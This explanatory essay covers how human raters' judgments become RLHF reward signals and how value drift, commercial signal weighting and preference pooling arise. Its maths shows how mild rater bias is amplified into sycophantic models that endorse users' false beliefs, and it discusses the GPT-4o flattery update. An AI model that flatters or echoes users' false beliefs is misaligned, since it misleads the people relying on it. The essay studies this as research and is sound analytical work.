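# Value drift in reward signals from human raters: rater preferences, commercial incentives and independence

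## How raters' judgments become a reward signal, and what can drift

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Answering questions well is a different task, so a company that wants to sell the model as an assistant trains it further, partly with human raters. The raters read the model's answers and choose the better ones, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and ChatGPT and Claude both depend heavily on it.

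A rater is a person whose judgment of a model's answer is used in training. Some raters are contractors paid by the company, and others are users who press a button under an answer. A reward signal is any score that training uses to make answers more or less likely, and a company usually combines several. The worry about value drift is that raters' preferences, or the way the company interprets their judgments, may change over time and change the model's positions too. Commercial incentives matter because the same company recruits the raters, designs the buttons and sells the model.

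### One comparison, from the rater to the trained model

In *Lecture 2* of his course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives an example in which a rater compares two answers to a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The model that wrote them has normally already been trained to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. One answer explains that molecules in the air scatter the shorter blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the first.

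An item of preference data consists of a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. Training needs a great many of these items. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that taught models to summarise Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons. The items do not include the rater's reasons. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but companies usually reduce the reply to a win or loss before training.

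A second model, the reward model, then has to give a score to any answer, including the vast majority that nobody has rated. The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied it to people who watched pairs of short clips of a program acting in a simulated environment and chose the better clip. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

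$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the scattering answer 2 and the vague answer 1. With a gap of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the scattering answer. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. This penalty, called the loss, is 0.31 if the rater picks the scattering answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the vague one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which accompanies an open dataset of human preferences, lists both values and a variant that triples the loss when the rater marked the preference as strong rather than slight.

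The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater rejected: 0.27 when the rater makes the expected choice and 0.73 when the rater makes the surprising one. Over many comparisons, if the reward model is flexible enough, the scores settle where the predicted split equals the observed one. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the scattering answer, the gap between the two scores settles at about 1; if 90 do, it settles at about 2.2. So a reward gap, the average reward of answers with some trait minus that of answers without it, partly reflects how far raters agreed and doesn't directly measure how much better anyone thought the preferred answer was.

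Only differences between scores count in this formula. Adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions the same, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The zero point matters for drift because a raw score of 3 from one year's reward model can't be compared with a 3 from the next year's until both models score the same reference answers.

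Next comes the step that changes the language model itself. It writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones. Left alone, this would reward any oddity that the reward model happens to overrate, so the training objective usually subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

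$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the penalty subtracts $0.69\beta$ from its reward. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and to keep its answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on with raters' choices.

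*Lecture 10* by Lambert derives the optimum of this objective: each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the two sky answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the scattering answer 73% of the time (counting only these two), which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to one, so the model almost never gives the answer the minority preferred. The developer chooses how strongly training pushes the model away from its starting behaviour, which is called the optimisation pressure.

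Lambert reports that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi, two Chinese families of models, omit the penalty. He ties the change to training on tool use, where a model works through many steps with other software, and notes that rewards a program can check are much less prone to this kind of overshoot than reward models are. The case for some restraint still holds where raters' judgments supply the reward. Another variation, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it starts from the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies.

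Raters then compare answers from the newly trained model, developers fit a new reward model to those comparisons, and training runs again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, points out that the trained model can therefore change which comparisons come next. For example, once a model stops giving vague answers, raters no longer have the chance to reject them.

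### Who does the judging

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to pick only 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) says they came from the platforms Upwork and ScaleAI. Their rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts, some written by the contractors and the rest by OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues say the result fits the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

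A paid rater's judgment is partly the employer's. Raters in an earlier summarisation project had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their contractors detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on performance. The contractors ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good quality control, but it also means that a change in the researchers' taste would pass through the instructions into the ratings.

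In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that most of the work on large models used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model. In one project, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. The workers were overwhelmingly English-speaking Americans aged 25 to 34 with master's degrees, and only nine of the 50 papers on large models documented their workforce well. The survey's search ended in February 2023. The industry has grown a great deal since then, but companies have not become much more open about whom they hire.

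Users form a far larger pool of raters. OpenAI's 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback helps teach the models how to apply the company's written principles. Nobody screens these raters or gives them instructions. They also rate answers to their own questions, which often contain an opinion. Lambert's *Preference Data* relays a question from John Schulman, a member of the InstructGPT team, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy (rewarding agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy). A company can assign the two roles to different contractors, but it can't separate them for users.

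The remaining source is AI judges, which take the place of human raters. People write a set of principles, and a language model compares answers by them. In an early case that Kirk and colleagues describe, Bai and colleagues wrote the principles themselves, called them a constitution, and had a model apply them during training. Such a judge does not tire, and its standards stay the same as long as the company keeps the same model and text. But people still choose the wording, and Kirk and colleagues point out that the instruction to be "as ethical and harmless as possible" leaves a good deal to interpretation. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the work between people and AI judges for their latest models.

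### Drift of what, and from what

"Drift" can refer to the raters, the reward signal or the model, and any one of these can change without the others.

Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a pool of raters, judges the same items. For example, a contractor picks the scattering sentence over the vague one in January. In June, after several thousand more comparisons, she sees the same pair and picks the vague one because it now seems friendlier to her. A pool can drift even if no individual rater's judgments change, if the company replaces half of its contractors with people who have different tastes.

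Reward-signal drift is a change between rounds of training in what the combined reward signal favours. It can happen even if users' preferences stay the same. In the April 2025 update of GPT‑4o, which made ChatGPT more flattering, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the early assessment that the changes in that update together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

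Model value drift is a change during training in the positions a model takes on questions of value. For example, after supervised fine-tuning a model might present both sides when asked whether assisted dying should be legal, then argue for one side after further training on raters' preferences. This can happen even when the raters' judgments and the reward signal don't change, because more training pushes the model further towards the answers the signal already rewarded.

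These claims mean little without a stated baseline. For raters, the natural baseline is their own earlier verdicts on an anchor set, a fixed set of items they rate again at intervals. Without it, a falling share of votes for long answers could come from a change in the raters or in the long answers. Stiennon and colleagues monitored raters' agreement with researchers throughout their project, but that measure misses drift if researchers and raters shift together. For the reward signal, the baseline is the previous round's signal on the same answers, and the comparison should use the reward gap, never raw scores.

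The baseline for the model could be the version before any preference training, the last release, or a written statement of intended behaviour such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These can give opposite results. A new version that flatters less than the last release has moved away from that release and closer to the written statement, so whether this is drift or repair depends on the baseline. The penalty in the training formula doesn't resolve this either. It measures how far the probabilities of whole texts have moved, and a harmless new habit of writing in bullet points may increase the penalty more than a changed answer to a yes-or-no moral question.

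### Where commercial interest can enter

A company's commercial interests can influence whom it hires as raters, what it tells them, which signals it collects, how it weights those signals, and which trained version of the model it releases.

The process starts with hiring raters and writing their instructions, and outsiders see little of either. The buyer and vendor agree on the instructions before work begins. According to Lambert, a contract of about $500,000 may cover only six weeks of deliveries. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions, but most companies keep theirs private. A company worried about losing subscribers could ask its contractors to favour a warm tone, and the ratings would then reflect that commercial aim even if no rater had thought about subscriptions.

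A reward can only reflect the signals that developers collect. A thumbs-up reaches the company within seconds and costs it almost nothing, but it is much harder to record whether the advice still looked good a month later. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers may also infer preferences from behaviour, such as how long someone stays on a page or whether they ask the same question again. This data is commercially useful regardless of how well it reflects the quality of an answer.

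Changing the weights of reward signals can change which answer training favours, even when every individual judgment in the data stays the same. OpenAI's post on the GPT‑4o update states that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the behaviour that training produces. In a hypothetical company with two signals, the contractors' reward model scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. With weights of 0.8 for the contractors' signal and 0.2 for the users', the candid answer leads by half a point. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by a quarter of a point. The order flips once the contractors' weight falls below 0.6.

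Unlike the reward signal, the release decision changes no model's parameters, because training has already ended, but it affects what millions of people receive. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two random groups use different versions of a product. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and patterns of use. A company that trains several candidates and keeps launching the one that users return to most is selecting for whatever brings them back, and an audit of the reward signal alone would miss this. The choice can also affect later training, because OpenAI takes some of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning from existing models.

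### What the method takes for granted

Fitting one score to many people's choices requires assumptions about preferences. Lambert and colleagues trace these assumptions back through economics, control theory and the psychology of reward. Three of the assumptions matter most for drift.

The method assumes that preferences are stable, so that a rater's choice in one month is still good evidence of what that rater, or anyone like them, prefers in another. It also assumes that preferences are consistent in the strict numerical sense defined by the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the two gaps of 1 add up to 2, so raters must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Finally, it assumes that a single number can represent everything that makes an answer better. A gap of 1 fits both a population in which everyone leans mildly towards A and one in which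 73% would always choose A and 27% would always choose B, though a company might want to treat the two populations very differently.

Practitioners know that these are simplifications. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature, and argues in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift both during and after labelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments shaped by instructions, time pressure and culture, so two reasonable raters may disagree. The 2017 work on video clips made one allowance for error, a 10% chance that the person answered at random. That constant covers carelessness but not changes of mind. If a company pools comparisons from January and June, the reward model fits one score to both, and a real shift in the raters' taste looks like ordinary disagreement in the data.

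## Theory: how a small rater bias becomes a change in behaviour

A reward model that treats a shift in raters' taste as ordinary disagreement still passes the shift on to training, which can enlarge it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) amplifies one trait, agreement with a user's false belief. They first take the reward as given and calculate its effect in training, then ask which pattern of choices in the raters' comparisons would produce such a reward.

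### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

The optimum that Lambert derives is easier to work with here in terms of $s = 1/\beta$, the strength of the optimisation pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter $\beta$ for this strength, the reverse of the convention above.) The trained model then gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s\, r(x,y)}}{Z_s(x)}$$

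where $Z_s(x)$ is the average of $e^{sr}$ over the starting model's answers. Let $g$ be any measure of a trait, for example 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of $g$ after training is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{sr}$, divided by $Z_s$. Subtracting the average before training leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\, e^{s r}\right)}{Z_s}$$

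The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a trait becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that have it tend to carry larger reward weights than its other answers. The right-hand side depends only on the starting model and the reward, so a developer could in principle calculate the change before training.

In one of the experiments' prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that he thinks it can. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with him, 70% correct him, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. At strength 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Their weight is then 0.49 against 0.70 for the corrections, so agreement rises to about 41%. At strength 4, with the same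 raters and reward model, the multiplier is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and agreement rises to about 76%.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues remark that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, effectively escapes the amplification, but this holds only while the pressure is moderate. If the starting model agrees 1% of the time, the same half-point gap raises agreement to less than 2% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 4, but to about 60% at strength 10.

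When $s$ is small, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1 + sr$, and the formula reduces to a quantity that is much easier to measure. The share of agreeing answers changes by roughly $s \times p(1-p)$ times the average reward gap, where $p$ is the starting share. For the muscle example at strength 1, this approximation gives a rise of 10.5 percentage points, and the exact figure is 11.4. Under weak pressure, the sign of the average reward gap therefore determines the direction of the change.

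Average reward can be a poor guide to the effect of strong training, because $e^{sr}$ gives enormous weight to a few top-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement has the higher average reward and becomes more common under weak training, but less common under strong training because a handful of corrections score very highly. The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, the most charming ones, score 3. Corrections score 0.85 higher on average, and at strength 1 agreement falls from 30% to 24%. At strength 2 it rises from 30% to 55%, so an auditor who checked only the average gap would miss the problem.

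A developer can also apply pressure with no training at all, by having the model write $N$ answers and returning the one with the highest score. For a particular answer to win, the other $N-1$ must all score lower. If $U(y)$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$, the change in the trait is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of } N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

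Only the order of the scores matters here. In the muscle example, every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, so the returned answer agrees unless all $N$ drafts are corrections. It agrees 51% of the time with two drafts, 76% with four and 94% with eight, whether the lead is 0.01 or 0.5. The size of the lead matters when the scores overlap. If each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the lead is 0.5, the higher-scoring of two drafts agrees 36% of the time.

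### How raters' choices produce the gap

Optimisation can only enlarge a bias that the reward already contains, so the gap has to come from the comparisons. Comparing two agreeing answers reveals nothing about agreement. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer $y_1$ beside a correcting answer $y_0$. For each of them, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer into log-odds, the score difference that the Bradley-Terry formula would need to explain it, and take the average:

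$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model is flexible and has unlimited data, $B$ equals the average reward gap. The gap of 0.5 in the muscle example corresponds to 62% of raters preferring the agreeing answer, which is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 76% at strength 4. Even a 55–45 split would raise it to 49%.

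$B$ can be positive both on a prompt from someone who thinks climate change is a hoax and on a prompt from someone who exaggerates it, so the bias need not favour either side of a public dispute. The reward model then learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, and balancing the dataset between the two camps would not prevent this.

Agreement can win most comparisons even when $B$ is negative, because log-odds give great weight to rare, lopsided defeats. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% give dangerous advice and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is about −0.09. Training at strength 1 still raises agreement from 30% to 37%, because it nearly eliminates the dangerous answers and promotes the popular ones.

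Real choices never fit the formula exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a weaker result that allows for error. The reward gap is at least

$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If they lie between 10% and 90%, a $B$ of 0.5 guarantees a positive gap only while the average error stays below 4.5 percentage points. In one of their counterexamples, with four possible answers, $B$ is 0.32 and the fitted gap is −0.07. So a mild bias in the ratings is weak evidence about the reward model, and an auditor has to look at the scores as well.

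A rater might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, a preference that audits of preference data have measured, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs do most harm when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that this therefore produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does. They do not test the conjecture, but if it is right, it counts against relying on users' ratings of answers to their own prompts.

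### When two signals disagree

Changing the weights of two signals can reverse which answer training favours, and the amplification formula adds how far behaviour then moves. Suppose a company's contractor signal favours correction by 0.5 and its user-approval signal favours agreement by 1.5. (These numbers are also invented and describe no real company.) If user approval has weight $w$, the combined gap in favour of agreement is

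$$1.5w - 0.5(1-w) = 2w - 0.5$$

which turns positive once user approval carries more than 25% of the weight. If 30% of the starting answers agree with the false belief, ideal training gives these results:

| Weight on user approval | Combined gap | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | −0.1 | 28% | 22% |
| 25% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | +0.1 | 32% | 39% |
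| 50% | +0.5 | 41% | 76% |

Raising the weight from 20% to 30% changes agreement by about 4 points at strength 1 and about 17 points at strength 4. At 30%, the company could still truthfully report that its contractors' signal carried 70% of the weight. Adding a signal reduces the influence of the existing ones, as OpenAI suspected had happened in the GPT‑4o update.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the user-approval model's scores were twice as spread out, its gap would be 3 and the reversal would come at a weight of about 14%. A team that retrains one reward model without adjusting the weights can therefore cross the threshold by accident, because retraining can change the scale.

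### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop the amplification. They require that the trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Among all the models that meet this condition, they look for the one closest to the normally trained model, by the same measure of distance as the training penalty. There is exactly one, and a developer can reach it by ordinary training on a reward with a deduction $\lambda$ for agreeing answers to false-belief prompts:

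$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{sr}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. In the muscle example, the deduction is 0.5 at every strength, which cancels the lead and holds agreement at 30%. In the example with a few charming answers, it is zero at strength 1 and about 0.53 at strength 2, so a developer who increases the strength has to recalculate it. Because the deduction is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, training can still favour the clearer or better-written answers within each group.

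A separate deduction for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single deduction that limits agreement on average. They did not train a model with either deduction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of $N$ answers.

The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain false beliefs, and both are hard to build. An answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without explicitly agreeing, and training against an imperfect detector favours whatever flattery it misses. The correction has to identify false beliefs because a deduction on every prompt would penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. On a question such as whether assisted dying should be legal, nobody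 can label a user's belief true or false, so the penalty cannot correct a model that learns to echo each user's moral views.

### Experiments on public reward models

The theory links the sign of the gap to the direction of the change but does not establish how often real reward models favour agreement. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues used trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions from the SycophancyEval test set. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user rejects the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, 64 with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

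Correcting answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no less biased.

Next, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and picked the best of $N$ answers from a separate model whose only fine-tuning was supervised. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. The same model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

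The split result is a weaker test than it looks, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the winning answers, so some match was almost guaranteed. It is still informative that gaps measured on answers written to specification carried over to a different model's own answers. The comparison after reinforcement learning covers only one pair of models.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a confound in how they measured the gaps. The instruction to support the user may also produce warmer, more assertive prose, and they did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the 30–40% could reflect a preference for encouraging prose. In at least one prompt, the user expresses no false belief but asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The rate is best read as a rough estimate for small public reward models, since companies often use much larger, private ones.

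### Pooling raters who differ

The argument so far treats raters as one population with one probability of choosing each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a choice depends on something missing from the reward model's input, which the paper calls hidden context. This could be the rater's identity or the standard the rater applied. The paper also mentions the day of the week and the month of the year, so rater drift is a case of hidden context, because the date affects the choice but is not in the reward model's input.

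Their example is a company whose chatbot advises American students on college applications. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on all customers' pooled ratings, so it mentions the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

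Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling makes the reward model rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other candidates. The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate against its opponents equals its average observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimisation follows the same ranking even though it has no separate reward model.

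*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks another colour below it, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue.

The Borda count can also rank answers differently from their average benefit to raters. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Nearly everyone values answer B at 3, and everyone values answer C at 2. A has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. Yet B has the higher Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57, because nearly everyone prefers it to C. This difference can be an advantage, since a rule that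 followed average value would give a small group with extreme preferences more power. No method can recover the averages from comparisons alone, because comparisons do not record how strong a preference is.

Hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, because the learned ranking then agrees with the ranking by average value. The two rankings can disagree when the hidden context affects some answers more than others, as family income does for answers about the Pell Grant.

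The most important consequence for drift is that the ranking depends on which answers appear in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups of raters and three possible answers. Raising the third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how adding near-duplicates of one answer can also change the scores of the rest. Since each round of training changes which answers raters compare, the reward signal can drift between rounds even if every rater's taste stays the same.

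The effect depends on how far apart the options' win rates are, as well as on their order. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries come first in the Borda count, though their average value is the lowest. But they win only 50.3% of comparisons, so training at strength 4 would raise their share by about one percentage point.

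The voting rule also depends on how a company prepares its data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several raters' votes to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the method respects pairwise majorities if a single rater judges each comparison. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda result also requires a reward model that can give any answer any score. The steps for cleaning the data determine how disagreements between raters are settled, whether or not anyone at the company thinks of them that way.

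Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling ratings, using an open Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT‑3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on the pooled data.

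The proposed remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range reduced the harmful choices to between 13% and 20%, depending on the version. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but 53% in the two combined. If a company rewrites its instructions to raters halfway through a project and then pools old and new ratings, a fall in explained variation could reveal the mixture.

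### Raters who misreport

Under a Borda count, people can gain by misstating their preferences. In the colour example, suppose the three who favour blue pretend to like red least, choosing green over red. The scores become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so blue wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formally analyses two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences. Under both, a rater can sometimes get a model they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Under one of them, a single rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that affects nobody's satisfaction.

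Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic theorem about voting to prove that any method under which honest reporting is always a rater's best choice can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction among $k$ raters. They propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes a cautious version of the median, which leaves only a limited incentive to misreport. This method rests on extra assumptions and needs enough varied comparisons from each person. A company could collect those from contractors, but hardly from users who rarely give feedback.

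These are worst-case results about people who care what the final model does and know how to influence it. A contractor who supplies a few hundred comparisons out of tens of thousands has little reason to rate strategically to influence the model. The results apply better to an organised group of users that wants a chatbot to favour its cause.

### Fixed rewards, ideal training and yes-or-no agreement

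The amplification formula covers a single round of training with a fixed reward, but companies train in several rounds. If each round's penalty measures distance from the previous round's model, the effects multiply. With an unchanged gap of 0.5 and strength 1, agreement in the muscle example rises from 30% to 41%, 54%, 66% and 76% over four rounds, the same result as one round at strength 4. If the penalty always measures distance from the original model, agreement stays at 41% after the first round. In practice, the gap would also change as raters saw new answers, and the formula cannot predict how.

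The theory also assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. The recipes that omit the distance penalty correspond to unlimited strength, and under the formula the model would then always give its top-scoring answer. In practice, the change is limited by when the developer stops training, so the theory is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

When a model cannot represent the ideal solution, training can even move its behaviour in the wrong direction. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy problem with three answers and one adjustable parameter, in which direct preference optimisation puts the answers in the wrong order and lowers the average reward. The same method raises the average reward when every pair of answers appears equally often in the data.

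The covariance formula applies to any graded trait, including how strongly an answer argues for legalising assisted dying, so it covers model value drift in general. The results on rater bias and the formula for the penalty only apply to yes-or-no traits, and many answers don't fit either category. For example, an answer that corrects the fact about muscle counts as a correction even if it then praises the user's excellent instincts.

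Applying the theory to a real product requires the starting model's answers, their reward scores and the effective strength of training, and companies rarely release all three. Outsiders cannot infer them from the product's behaviour either. In the simple example, the change in behaviour depends only on the strength multiplied by the gap, so a rise in agreement from 30% to 76% could come from a gap of 0.5 (62% of raters preferring agreement) at strength 4 or a gap of 2 (88%) at strength 1. New example answers in supervised fine-tuning could also cause the rise without any bias in the ratings. A company that kept its old models could distinguish these explanations by scoring the same answers again.

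## Experiments on raters and users: what they prefer and how stable it is

The amplification formula takes as given the share of raters who prefer one answer to another. Experiments on raters can test whether that share changes with different people, with the same people on another day, or when the question is asked differently. Any of these can change between training rounds.

### Different people, different favourites

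*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to include some that reflected their values or divided their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the model that scored highest. Unlike the contractors for InstructGPT, these raters received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so their scores are closer to their own preferences.

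Before the conversations, most participants agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered in a model, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were split on whether a model should share their values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. These stated wishes correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular replies. So a company could get a different reward signal from surveying its users than from recording their choices.

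The ranking of models changed with the raters' region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this movement may be chance, because the top ten models were almost tied when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, and nearly tied models can easily switch ranks. Performance also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly in ordinary conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

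People from different backgrounds also raise different subjects, which could make their preferences look more different than they are. About 11% of the links the team tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. To separate preference from topic, the team looked at groups of nearly identical prompts and found that individuals still disagreed about the replies. In one such group, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists.

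Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from samples matched to the British and American censuses, found each panel's favourite model, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller panels more often chose a model that other people liked less. In the American sample, panels of men chose models that suited everyone else less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white Americans slightly raised average satisfaction across the whole sample but lowered it among non-white participants, so a company that tracked only the average would have recorded an improvement. Even when the best model was chosen, an American participant shown it beside three others had at most a 45% chance of rating it highest.

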